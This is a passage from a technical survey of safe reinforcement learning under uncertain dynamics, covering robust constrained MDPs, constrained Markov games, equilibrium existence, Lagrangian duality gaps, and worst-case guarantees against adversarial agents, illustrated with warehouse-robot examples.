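The reformulation and the halving search are still valid if something else solves the inner problem, and the original tests are still evidence of how the method performs in practice. Kitamura and colleagues generated random environments with five constraints each and averaged their results over ten random seeds. They compared the epigraph method with a Lagrangian one in three settings: a set of five kernels, a rectangular Kullback–Leibler set and a single known kernel. The epigraph method quickly found feasible policies with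 low objective values in all three. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy in the Kullback–Leibler setting, and averaging its successive policies failed in the five-kernel setting. The researchers had the true optimum, from a linear programme, only for the known kernel, and the epigraph method came close to it there. In the other two settings, the results show that the epigraph method did better than the alternatives, but not how far it was from the best possible policy.

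### Switching between reward and constraints

Ma and colleagues' own method, rectified robust policy optimisation, also avoids Lagrange multipliers. It adapts CRPO, an earlier algorithm for problems without an uncertainty set. At each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case value for the reward and for each constraint. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the next step updates the policy to reduce that violation. If the reward is too far below the best acceptable value so far, the next step updates the policy to increase the reward. Otherwise, the method stores the policy and raises the reward target to that policy's worst-case reward.

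The printed pseudocode doesn't change the policy in this last case, so the algorithm would stay at the first acceptable policy forever. CRPO takes a step to improve the reward whenever all constraints hold, and a working version of the new method has to do something similar.

After $T$ rounds, the guarantee allows a shortfall in reward of order $1/\sqrt{T}+c$, where $c$ is the largest total variation distance between corresponding rows of any two admissible kernels. In the corridor, with a jam probability between 0.1 and 0.3, $c$ is at least 0.2. An earlier version of the paper omitted $c$ and was corrected after reviewers' comments. The permitted violation of the constraints also includes a term of order $c$, which does not shrink as the algorithm runs longer, so the safety guarantee weakens as the dynamics become more uncertain. Ma and colleagues add that an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty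 should have the same kind of bound, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer theirs.

Two experiments give some reason to account for uncertainty in the dynamics. In the first, an agent crosses a grid of four by six squares and must keep its expected discounted number of collisions below 0.2, with a discount factor of 0.99. This permits roughly one early collision in five runs. The agent trains on a dry floor and is tested on a slippery one. The robust method learned a longer, safer route, while ordinary CRPO took the shortest one. In the second, a car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06, and the worst case raises gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003. In that case, the robust method broke the speed limit less than the non-robust method did. Neither experiment tests whether switching between improving the reward and reducing constraint violations works better than adding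 a weighted penalty for violations to the objective.

A third experiment compares robust methods on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on energy use. Policy gradient without a constraint got the highest reward but exceeded the limit. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, switching got a higher reward than pricing. Because the experiment used only one simulated robot, it is weak evidence that switching is better in general.

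### Average cost

Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, extend these ideas to long-run averages. They minimise an objective cost $g_0$ while keeping other average costs $g_i$ below limits $b_i$, all in the worst case. Their algorithm looks for a policy that minimises a single number,

$$\max\Big\{\frac{g_0}{\lambda},\ \max_i\,(g_i-b_i+\zeta)\Big\},$$

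where $\zeta$ is a safety margin. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed scaling factor and not a price on violations. Without a margin, they set $\lambda=4/\varepsilon$ for a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, the first term is then at most $\varepsilon/4$, so any larger violation determines the maximum.

The algorithm is an actor-critic method in which the critic estimates worst-case costs from samples of the nominal kernel, and the actor then changes the policy to reduce the largest term. Each round needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples, and the number of rounds is of order $\lambda^2\varepsilon^{-2}$. The total is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ without a margin and $\varepsilon^{-4}\zeta^{-2}$ with one, because $\lambda$ is then $4/\zeta$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 64 million samples without a margin and 4 million with a margin of $\zeta=0.2$.

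The lower figure holds only if the optimal policy itself stays at least $\zeta$ below every limit. Slater's condition requires only that some policy does so, and that policy can be a poor one. In an irreducible model with an (s,a)-rectangular set, the stronger requirement implies that the agent does as well with the limits as without them. If the optimal policy were not already the best one without limits, a small shift of probability towards better actions would reduce its worst-case objective cost, and the margin would keep the new policy within the limits. In the corridor with one robot, a limit of 0.25 leaves a margin of 0.05, because the robot can always drive fast. A limit of 0.15 leaves no margin, because the best policy reaches the limit. The lower figure therefore doesn't apply when safety requires the agent to give up reward.

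The proof also assumes a link between the worst case and the nominal kernel. In each state, the current policy's choices are better or worse than the best policy's by some amount. Satheesh and colleagues assume that the worst-case difference between the two policies is at most a constant times the average of these amounts under the nominal kernel. Such a constant may not exist if the amounts have different signs. For example, if the current policy is worse by 1 in one state and better by 1 in another, it is worse by 0.2 on average when the states have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but better by 0.2 when the weights are reversed.

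This condition replaces one from work on discounted costs, which requires $\gamma\,p(s'\mid s,a)\le\beta\,\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$ for every admissible row $p$, where $\hat p$ is the nominal row and $\beta<1$. With $\gamma=0.99$, no admissible kernel can raise any transition probability more than about 1% above its nominal value, so a nominal jam probability of 0.2 could rise only to about 0.202. With $\gamma=1$, the condition is impossible to meet, because $p$ and $\hat p$ both sum to 1 over $s'$, which would require $\beta\ge 1$.

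Satheesh and colleagues also assume that every policy, combined with any admissible kernel, produces an irreducible process that doesn't move in a fixed cycle. This again excludes models in which a careful agent could avoid an accident forever.

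## Several agents with constraints of their own

In a game, whether an agent keeps its limit can depend on the other agents as well as on its own policy and the kernel. Altman and Shwartz introduced the constrained Markov game in 2000 to model this. Each agent $i$ has a reward, a cost and a limit $d_i$ on its long-run average cost $C_i$. Against fixed policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the others, its feasible policies are

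$$\Pi_i(\pi_{-i})=\big\{\pi_i:\ C_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}\le d_i\big\}.$$

A constrained Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that keeps every agent within its limit and under which no agent can raise its reward by switching to another policy that keeps it within its own limit. Such a switch may break another agent's limit.

### Private and shared limits

In the corridor with its original, known probabilities, jams take up 20% of the time if exactly one of robots A and B drives fast. Suppose only A has a limit, which allows jams up to 20% of the time. B earns more by driving fast whatever A does, so B always drives fast. A must then always drive slowly to keep jams at 20%. A earns 0.680 per step and B earns 0.800.

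If the same limit binds both robots, there are infinitely many equilibria. The corridor stays within the limit as long as the two probabilities of driving fast add up to at most 1, and each robot wants as much of that allowance as the other leaves. Any split that uses the whole allowance is an equilibrium, so the limit doesn't determine which robot has to hold back. A may earn 0.800 and B 0.680, or the reverse, or each may drive fast half the time and earn 0.740. If neither ever drove fast, each would earn 0.773, more than under the even split, but that isn't an equilibrium.

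A stricter private limit can leave no equilibrium. If A must keep jams to 15% of the time and B has no limit, B drives fast and the corridor is jammed at least 20% of the time, so A has no feasible policy. A shared limit of 15% avoids this problem because B then has to slow down too.

Some constraints don't couple the agents, because each depends only on the policy of the agent that has to keep it. Altman, Sarkar and Solan (2007) call these constraints orthogonal in *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player*. An example is a cap on how often a robot runs its own motor at full power, counted per clear step. Limits on collisions, jams or near misses are rarely orthogonal.

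### Attitudes to other agents' limits

*Constrained Games* (2009) argues that when limits are coupled, the modeller must specify the rewards, the constraints and how much each player cares whether the others keep their constraints. It studies three attitudes and finds completely different equilibrium behaviour under each. As Altman, Sarkar and Solan describe them, an indifferent player ignores the other's constraints and pursues its own reward. An aggressive player tries above all to make the other break its constraints. In the joint case, every constraint binds both players.

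The corridor examples above covered the indifferent and joint cases. To see how aggression changes the outcome, suppose B carries fragile goods and earns 0.85 per clear step at either speed, so it prefers to drive slowly and avoid jams. A has a private limit of 20%. If B is indifferent, B drives slowly, A drives fast, jams take up exactly 20% of the time, and A earns 0.800.

If B is aggressive, there is no equilibrium in stationary policies. Whenever A drives fast with positive probability, B always drives fast to break A's limit, so A has to drive slowly all the time. B then cannot break the limit, so it goes back to driving slowly for its own benefit, and A speeds up again. Altman, Sarkar and Solan report that, in zero-sum games, a pair of mutually optimal policies need not exist outside the indifferent case.

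Against an aggressive opponent, a player may use only policies that satisfy its constraints whatever the opponent does. A must therefore always drive slowly, which earns at least 0.680. The standard equilibrium concept assumes that opponents are indifferent to harming the player, so they may cause harm as a side effect but never seek it.

### Existence when the kernel is known

Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, restate Altman and Shwartz's existence theorem. Under this theorem, a constrained game with finitely many states and actions has a stationary equilibrium if it meets the strong Slater condition, which requires each agent to have a single policy that keeps all its costs strictly below their limits, whatever policies the others use. For average costs, every stationary joint policy must also produce a single recurrent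 class of states, possibly with some transient states.

The proof relies on the linear programme for a single constrained agent. Once the others' stationary policies are fixed, an agent's best responses are the optimal solutions of such a programme, with state-action frequencies as the unknowns. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues carry out this proof in *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes* (2008) for games in which each player controls its own process and affects the others only through costs. In their example, mobile phones choose their transmission power and antenna direction, and their signals interfere with one another at the base station. The set of optimal solutions is convex and has a closed graph, which is the condition on limits of best responses that the Big Match violates. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a joint policy in which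 every agent responds optimally to the rest.

Strict feasibility keeps the graph closed, and an example shows what happens without it. A courier can drive through an aisle or take a detour, and it prefers the aisle. A picker can enter the aisle or stay out. A near miss occurs whenever both are in the aisle, and the courier's limit on near misses is zero. The picker earns 1 if it meets the courier in the aisle, 0 if it enters alone, and 0.5 if it stays out.

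If the picker enters with any positive probability, the courier must always take the detour, and the picker would rather stay out. If the picker never enters, the courier always uses the aisle, and the picker would rather enter, so there is no stationary equilibrium. With a limit of 0.1, there is a stationary equilibrium in which the courier uses the aisle half the time and the picker enters 20% of the time. The courier can then stay strictly below its limit by taking the detour. The existence theorem does not apply to rules that forbid an event altogether, because a non-negative cost can never be strictly below a limit of zero.

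A milder version of the condition lets an agent's strictly feasible policy depend on what the others do. *Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) calls this the usual form, and calls the version that requires one policy for all cases the stronger, uniform form. It proves that stationary Nash equilibria exist in discounted games where the players contribute separately to rewards and transitions. These equilibria also hold against deviations that use memory.

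The uniform condition is a strong assumption for safety. If the cost measures harm in a shared environment, each agent must be able to keep that harm below the limit on its own, even against hostile opponents. Agents need not use this ability in equilibrium, however. Suppose A's limit on jams is 25% and B carries fragile goods. A meets the condition because it can keep jams at or below 20% by driving slowly, whatever B does. But in equilibrium A drives fast because B drives slowly. If B speeds up by mistake, jams rise to 28.6%, above A's limit.

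Finding an equilibrium is harder than proving that one exists. Singh and Hemachandra combine the players' linear programmes and their duals into one optimisation problem, whose objective is never negative and equals zero exactly at the equilibria. They do this for games in which one player controls the transitions and for games in which each player has its own process. The problem is non-convex in both cases, though it becomes a quadratic programme if neither player's constraints depend on the other's policy. They knew of no such formulation for general constrained games.

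Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023) note in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* that the usual method for games without constraints, which works backwards from the values of later states, generally fails when there are constraints. They also work with frequencies of states and actions, and extend the existence result to total rewards in games that end within a uniformly bounded expected time. Their theorem, like the others here, assumes a known transition kernel.

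### Prices on harm in potential games

Penalising violations in the reward works for a single agent with a known kernel but can fail with two agents. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows this for Markov potential games, in which the agents' interests are partly aligned. In these games, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its value changes by exactly as much as a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy. The class includes some traffic games and all games in which the agents have the same reward. When the limits apply to the joint policy, any joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ within them is a constrained equilibrium.

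Their counterexample has one state and two agents with a common reward. Each agent chooses between two actions, careful and bold. The reward is 3 if both are careful, 4 if both are bold, and 2 if they differ. The cost is 1 if both are bold and 0 otherwise, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 | 0 |
| Each bold with probability 0.707, independently | 3.086 | 0.5 |
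| Both bold or both careful, by a shared coin toss | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Both bold | 4 | 1 |

Agents that randomise independently can earn at most 3.086 within the cost limit. The Lagrangian relaxation has a value of 3.5, with a multiplier of 1 on cost. At that multiplier, it is optimal for both agents to play careful and also for both to play bold. Both playing bold incurs twice the permitted cost, so an algorithm that solves the relaxation can return an unsafe policy. The agents could achieve 3.5 within the limit if they shared a coin. Without one, their joint probabilities must be products of their separate ones, and these products do not form a convex set. The failure here comes from that non-convexity, whereas in the inspection example it came from the uncertain kernel.

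On an endless run, the agents can use a shared clock instead of the coin. If both are careful on odd steps and bold on even ones, they average a reward of 3.5 at a cost of 0.5, and neither gains by deviating. An algorithm that keeps adjusting the Lagrange multiplier on the cost can produce similar alternation. In this example, if the agents always take the best joint action for the current multiplier, they are bold when it is just below 1 and careful when it is just above. *The Lagrangian Method For Solving Constrained Markov Games* analyses an algorithm of this kind, in which agents solve the game for the current multiplier, simulate it over a fixed horizon and then adjust the multiplier. It reports that the resulting sequence of policies is a nonstationary Nash solution.

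Alatur and colleagues avoid Lagrange multipliers by having the agents change policies one at a time. The algorithm starts from a joint policy that satisfies the constraints. In each round, every agent solves a single-agent constrained problem to find a nearly best feasible response to the others' current policies, and only the agent with the largest gain switches. The algorithm stops when no agent would gain more than $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Every switch raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$, and the potential is bounded, so the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds.

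Agents that have to learn the game use on the order of $H^8/(\varepsilon^3\zeta^2)$ samples if they have a simulator, where $H$ is the episode length and $\zeta$ measures strict feasibility. If they have no simulator and must stay safe while learning, they use on the order of $H^{10}/(\varepsilon^5c^2)$ samples, for some $c$ no larger than $\zeta$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 100 million and 10 billion samples for $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=\zeta=c=1$. The second figure also depends on further assumptions.

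Taking turns requires coordination. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, designed a method that agents can run at the same time, each observing only the shared state and its own actions, rewards and costs. In each round, the method adds a penalty to both the potential and the cost for moving away from the current joint policy. If the penalty is large enough, the resulting problem has a single optimum. The agents approach it by taking steps that reduce the cost when it is too high and improve the objective otherwise. The penalty can only raise the cost, so a joint policy whose penalised cost is within the limit also has a true cost within the limit.

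Jordan and colleagues' method reaches an approximate constrained equilibrium with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that every step has at least some fixed probability of ending the episode, so it doesn't cover long-run averages. It also requires technical conditions on the constraints and the same cost function for all agents, with private costs left for future work. They tested the method on two simple simulated applications, a pollution tax and a market for distributed energy. The agents are independent in what they observe, but the guarantee requires them all to run the same algorithm, so it gives no protection against an agent that does something else.

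### Where the robust proof stops

The natural next step is to combine constraints with an uncertainty set. Each agent would maximise its worst-case average reward while keeping its worst-case average cost within the limit. The question is whether Roch and Wang's fixed-point argument still proves that an equilibrium exists.

For unconstrained irreducible games with rectangular sets, the argument needs only one equation per agent. With the others' policies fixed, agent $i$'s best worst-case average $g_i$ satisfies

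$$g_i+h_i(s)=\max_{\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r_i(s,a)+\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,h_i(s')\Big],$$

where $a$ is the joint action, $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ is the set of admissible rows and $h_i(s)$ measures the advantage of being in state $s$. The right-hand side is linear in the agent's action probabilities. Its best responses are therefore the policies that, in every state, mix only among the maximising actions, and this set is convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

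This argument no longer works when there is a limit on cost. The worst-case cost has its own equation and its own worst kernel, and a best response has to balance the two equations. Choosing the best actions for either one ignores the other. The linear programme finds this balance for a known kernel, but it doesn't carry over to an uncertainty set, because a policy then no longer has a single table of frequencies.

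The set of best responses can then fail to be convex. The following example and the arguments based on it are not from a published source, but they can be checked in a few lines. A carrier makes short and long trips from a depot, waiting as needed so that all trips take the same time. A long trip earns 1, adds one unit of staff exposure, and leads to crossing 1. From there, the carrier can either return to the depot or take a shortcut that earns another 1 and leads to crossing 2. A short trip goes straight to crossing 2, where a shortcut earns 1 and adds one unit of exposure. The carrier takes the shortcut at crossing 1 with probability $a$ and the one at crossing 2 with probability $b$. Only the share of long trips is uncertain, and it lies between 0.5 and 1. The limit is 1.25 units of exposure per trip.

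Long trips bring more reward and more exposure than short ones, whatever the carrier does. The worst case for the reward is therefore a share of 0.5, and the worst case for exposure is a share of 1:

$$\text{reward}=\tfrac12(1+a)(1+b),\qquad \text{exposure}=1+ab\le 1.25 .$$

| $a$ | $b$ | Worst-case reward | Worst-case exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
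| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.250 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.320 | 1.391 |

Only the policies in the top two rows are optimal within the limit, and the policy halfway between them, in the last row, violates the limit. A convex set is connected, so no change of coordinates can turn these two isolated points into a convex set.

With a second player the equilibrium no longer exists, so this is more than an obstacle to the proof. A helper at crossing 1 decides whether to assist the carrier. The carrier earns 1.2 from the shortcut there with assistance and 0.8 without. The helper earns 1 if either it assists or the carrier takes the shortcut, but not both, and nothing otherwise.

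If the helper assists more than half the time, the carrier's only best response is $a=1$, but the helper then prefers never to assist. If it assists less than half the time, the carrier's only best response is $a=0.25$, but the helper then prefers always to assist. If it assists exactly half the time, both policies are best responses for the carrier. But the helper is willing to mix only if $a=0.5$, which is not a best response. The game therefore has no stationary equilibrium.

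This game meets every condition of the existence theorem for known kernels except that its kernel is uncertain. A carrier that never takes the shortcut at crossing 1 has a worst-case exposure of 1, well below its limit, whatever the helper does. Every trip returns to the depot. The uncertainty set is a single interval, so it is rectangular. Making the game irreducible does not produce an equilibrium. The game becomes irreducible if the carrier's choices misfire 1% of the time and at most 99% of trips are long, but the same argument applies with slightly different numbers. If the share of long trips were known to be 0.75, there would be an equilibrium, with $a=1$, $b=0.5$ and a helper that never assists.

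Altman and Shwartz's theorem therefore has no direct robust counterpart for stationary policies. In this example, an equilibrium exists if the carrier can remember at crossing 2 whether its trip was long. In that equilibrium, the carrier always takes the shortcut at crossing 1. At crossing 2, it takes the shortcut on every short trip and on a quarter of long trips. The helper never assists.

### Drawing policies at the start

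Another repair works in general, but for a weaker kind of guarantee. Suppose each agent draws a deterministic stationary policy at random before the run and follows it forever, as in Zhang, Shi and colleagues' duality result for a single agent. Each agent chooses the probability of drawing each policy. Suppose also that the kernel doesn't depend on which policies are drawn.

When the other agents' drawing probabilities are fixed, an agent's expected average reward under each kernel is linear in its own drawing probabilities, because it is a weighted average over finitely many combinations of policies. The worst-case expected reward over the uncertainty set is a minimum of linear functions, so it is concave. The worst-case expected cost is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. The agent therefore maximises a concave function over a convex set, and its best responses form a convex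 set.

The argument also needs the best-response map to have a closed graph, meaning that limits of best responses are best responses. Strict feasibility is used again here, and it now means that each agent has a draw that keeps its worst-case expected cost below the limit by a margin, whatever the others draw. Mixing a little of that draw into any feasible one gives a draw that also has a margin, so it stays feasible when the others' draws change slightly. The set of feasible draws therefore cannot shrink suddenly, and the graph is closed. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium among draws. The proof needs no condition on which states can be reached from which others, and the uncertainty set doesn't have to be rectangular.

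In the carrier's game, the carrier draws "both shortcuts" with probability 0.25, "crossing 1 only" with 0.25 and "crossing 2 only" with 0.5. The helper draws "always assist" or "never assist" with equal probability. The carrier's worst-case expected reward is 1.25 and its worst-case expected exposure is exactly 1.25, so the limit holds. But in a quarter of runs the carrier uses both shortcuts forever, and its exposure is between 1.5 and 2 units per trip.

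The equilibrium also assumes that no agent learns from the others' actions. After one visit to crossing 1, the helper knows which action the carrier has drawn there and can respond to it from then on, earning 1 per visit instead of 0.5 on average. In the Big Match, tossing a coin to choose between stopping at once and never stopping guarantees player 1 an average of 1/2 against an opponent that fixes its predictions at the start, but only 0 against one that can change them during the run.

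With a known kernel, such draws would often be unnecessary. Altman, Sarkar and Solan show that when costs are discounted and a single player controls the transitions, that player can match the expected costs of any draw with a stationary policy. With several admissible kernels, the matching policy may differ between kernels, so the equilibrium among draws need not withstand deviations to policies that randomise at every step, either.

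## One constraint against every opponent

In an equilibrium, an agent stays within its safety limit as long as the other agents follow their equilibrium policies. But a robot in a shared warehouse may meet machines that are faulty, badly programmed or hostile, and a safety rule should hold against those too.

Suppose two robots keep meeting head-on in an aisle. At each meeting, each robot either passes on its own left or right, or waits. They both get past if they choose the same side and collide if they choose different sides. A robot that moves while the other waits gets past safely. Getting past earns 1, waiting and colliding earn 0, and each collision has a cost of 1.

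If both robots always pass left, they are in equilibrium and never collide. If one switches to the right, they collide at every meeting, even though the other still follows its equilibrium strategy.

Suppose a robot must keep its collision rate at 0.1 or below whatever the other robot does. If the other robot always passes right, the two collide whenever the first passes left, so the first can pass left with probability at most 0.1. The same limit applies to passing right, because the other robot might always pass left. The first robot therefore has to wait at 80% of meetings or more.

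| Policy | Rate of getting past if the other always passes left | Lowest rate of getting past | Highest collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left or right by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left 0.1, right 0.1, otherwise wait | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against an opponent that always passes left, the robot gets past only when it also passes left, so no stationary policy within the limit can guarantee a rate above 0.1. A policy that adapts to the opponent's past moves can do better against a cooperative partner.

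### Equilibrium floors and security levels

An agent's security level is the best reward it can guarantee on its own, against all policies of the others and all admissible kernels:

$$\underline{g}_i=\sup_{\pi_i}\ \inf_{\pi_{-i}}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\ g_{P,i}^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}.$$

The floor in a robust Nash equilibrium also holds for all admissible kernels, but it assumes the other players' policies stay fixed. In the passing example, the equilibrium floor is 1, while the security level is 0.5 without a collision limit and 0.1 with a limit of 0.1.

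An equilibrium floor is never below the security level, because the agent could always switch to a policy that guarantees that level. But this compares only the payoffs, and the equilibrium policy itself may guarantee much less, as "always left" does.

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies do give this protection. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) calls a player's best worst-case strategy its security strategy and computes it with a linear programme. By the minimax theorem, the two players' guarantees coincide, and their security strategies form an equilibrium. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) notes that equilibrium policies in zero-sum games with states also guarantee the game's value whatever the other player does. For games of fixed length, *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (2025) describes a "safety level" policy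 that gives the same guarantee without relying on the history of play.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies this idea to a contest between two robots, where a robot loses immediately if it breaks a safety rule. Under one further assumption, safety and performance combine into a single zero-sum payoff. The discounted game then has a value, and some stationary policy guarantees it against every opponent. The paper defines a policy's exploitability as the gap between this value and the policy's worst-case payoff. If the opponent in the aisle only wanted to stop the robot from getting past, the value would be 0.5 and "always left" would have an exploitability of 0.5. The guarantee covers only the combined payoff, so it doesn't separately limit how often the robot breaks the safety rule.

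### Opponents as part of the uncertainty

An agent can treat the other agents' behaviour as unknown dynamics. Suppose robot A always drives slowly in the corridor. The chance $p$ of a jam is 0.05 if robot B drives slowly, 0.125 if B drives fast, and something in between if B randomises. For A, B's behaviour is equivalent to uncertainty about $p$ between 0.05 and 0.125. If the clearing probability $q$ is also uncertain, between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst share of jammed time occurs at $p=0.125$ and $q=0.4$, and is $0.125/0.525=0.238$.

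Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, prove an exact version of this equivalence for a team with some compromised agents. The team plans a joint action, and the compromised agents may replace their own parts of it before the team acts. For each planned action, the uncertainty set contains every outcome distribution that these replacements can produce, including mixtures. The set is (s,a)-rectangular if the attackers see the planned action before choosing their replacements, and s-rectangular if they don't.

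In the aisle, this difference in timing determines whether the robot can guarantee getting past. A robot that passes on each side with probability 0.1 collides at a rate of at most 0.1 with an opponent that chooses at the same time. An opponent that first sees which way the robot is turning can always choose the other side, which doubles the rate to 0.2. To stay within the limit against this opponent, the robot can move at only 10% of meetings, and it has no guarantee of getting past. The operator therefore needs to know how quickly other machines can react.

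The set still covers only the behaviour the modeller lists, so it has to include parking across the corridor if B might do that. Sun and Wang also assume no limit on attackers' total interference. If B can misbehave on at most 100 steps, a rectangular set would let it misbehave for ever and greatly overstate the long-run harm.

### Checking a fixed policy

Once agent $i$ commits to a stationary policy $\pi_i$, the worst case is an ordinary Markov decision process in which a single adversary maximises the cost. In each state, the adversary chooses a joint action $b$ for the other agents and then an admissible row of the kernel. Because one adversary chooses for all the other agents, the calculation already allows for any coordination between them. As with an uncertain kernel alone, memory gives the adversary no advantage.

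Sun and Wang prove the corresponding result for episodes of fixed length, even when the attackers randomise and remember everything they have observed. Their proof requires the policy under attack to depend only on the current state and the step number. If that policy uses memory, the attackers may need memory too.

For long-run averages, the textbook linear programme for decision processes, written from the adversary's side, gives the worst-case cost:

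$$\min_{g,\,h}\ g\quad\text{subject to}\quad g+h(s)\ \ge\ \sum_{a}\pi_i(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a,b)+\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a,b}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,h(s')\Big]\ \text{ for all } s,b .$$

Here $a$ is agent $i$'s own action, and $h(s)$ measures the future cost that results from being in state $s$. If the sets have finitely many corner points, as interval sets do, an extra unknown and one linear condition per corner point can replace each maximum.

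The constraint implies that the expected cost at any step is at most $g$ plus the expected drop in $h$ from that step to the next. When these bounds are added over $n$ steps, the intermediate values of $h$ cancel, which leaves

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}c_t\Big]\ \le\ g+\frac{\max_s h(s)-\min_s h(s)}{n}.$$

This bound holds from every starting state and against every opponent in the model. In the corridor, with A driving slowly, the solution is $g=0.238$, and $h$ is 1.905 higher when the corridor is jammed than when it is clear. The expected share of jammed time over the first 100 steps is therefore at most 0.257. The linear programme also covers the start-up phase, which a limit on the long-run average alone does not.

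The smallest $g$ equals the worst-case average cost in an irreducible model. In a multichain model, it is the highest worst-case average cost over all starting states, so it may overstate the worst case from a particular state.

Opponents may also interfere with an agent's sensors. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, consider attackers that slightly alter the agent's observations. For a fixed deterministic policy, they collect every action the policy might choose for an observation close to the true state. They then define a discounted worst-case cost by assuming the agent takes the most costly of these actions at every later step. Their printed training formula uses the least costly action instead, which would give a best case and is probably a misprint.

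### Minimising one worst-case cost

A designer who wants the policy with the lowest worst-case cost has to solve a zero-sum game between the agent and a single adversary that controls both the opponents and the kernel. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) uses such a game for discounted cost, with a controller on one side and a source of disturbances on the other. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) notes that finite discounted games of this kind have an equilibrium in stationary policies and that neither side gains from using the history. If $\mu$ stands for all the adversary's choices and $C^{\pi,\mu}$ for the resulting cost, then

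$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\mu}C^{\pi,\mu}=\max_{\mu}\min_{\pi}C^{\pi,\mu}.$$

For average cost, the equality also holds in stationary policies if the game is irreducible. Without irreducibility it can fail, as in the Big Match.

This equality holds here because all the adversaries try to raise the same cost. In a robust game where each agent has its own worst kernel, it isn't guaranteed even when the rewards are opposed. The equality also requires that the opponents can coordinate through a shared random signal. If they have to randomise independently, the worst case for a fixed policy stays the same, but the right-hand side of the equation may be smaller.

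With a single safety constraint, the cost-minimising policy stays within the limit against every opponent if the value of this game is at or below that limit. If the value is higher, no policy can guarantee this, even one with memory. In the corridor, the value is 0.238, so A can guarantee a limit of 0.25 by itself but not one of 0.2. To guarantee the stricter limit, the operators would have to restrict B or clear jams faster.

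In the aisle, the value is 0 because a robot that always waits never collides. Such a robot is useless, so the designer also needs to include a reward.

### Adding a reward

The opponent that is worst for reward can differ from the one that is worst for harm, just as the worst kernels can differ. Suppose a robot at a blind junction can enter or wait, while another robot dawdles or rushes through. If the other robot dawdles, entering earns a reward of 0.2. If it rushes, entering earns 1 because the way ahead clears quickly, but the robots have a near miss. Waiting earns nothing and causes no near miss.

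If a robot enters with probability $x$, its worst-case reward is $0.2x$, when the opponent dawdles, and its worst-case near-miss rate is $x$, when the opponent rushes. If the near-miss rate is limited to 0.1, the robot can enter at 10% of meetings and guarantee a reward of 0.02.

Suppose the designer instead penalises near misses, with a multiplier setting the size of the penalty, and lets one adversary minimise the combined score. With a multiplier of 0.5, this adversary always dawdles, because the lost reward lowers the score more than the penalty for a near miss would. The robot therefore enters every time and appears perfectly safe, although an opponent that rushed would cause a near miss at every meeting. The robot always enters if the multiplier is below 1 and always waits if it is above 1. With the multiplier at its best value of 1, the penalised problem has a value of 0.1, five times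 the reward that the robot can guarantee within the limit.

The designer can check a fixed policy correctly by running the linear programme once for the cost and once for the reward. Finding the best policy is the single-agent problem with a larger uncertainty set, so the duality gap can occur here too.

### Rules that forbid a state

The mismatch between the two adversaries does no harm when the safety rule forbids entering certain states. Each action in each state is then either safe or unsafe, regardless of the rest of the policy, so the designer can remove the unsafe actions before considering the reward.

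*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the maximal robust invariant set, the largest set of states from which an agent can obey the rule for ever, whatever the adversary does. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall. At each step it can reduce its speed by at most 1, and then it moves forward as many cells as its new speed. While it is moving, another robot can push it one extra cell.

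From a speed of 3, a robot that brakes as hard as possible moves up to three cells, then up to two, and then stops, so it needs five free cells. With only four, it hasn't broken any rule yet, but it can't avoid the wall if the other robot keeps pushing, so this state lies outside the invariant set.

In a finite model, the designer can find the set by elimination:

1. Start with all the states that the rule allows.
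2. Delete every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set under some choice by the opponents and some admissible kernel.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to delete.

The number of rounds is at most one more than the number of states. Randomising doesn't help the agent, since any positive probability of an unsafe action breaks the rule. So in the aisle, under a rule against ever colliding, the agent can only wait.

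Li and colleagues use a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is negative in a forbidden state, and give each run the value of its lowest margin. For an agent action $u$ and an adversary action $a$, the best achievable worst-case value satisfies

$$Q(s,u,a)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{u'}\min_{a'}Q(s',u',a')\Big\},$$

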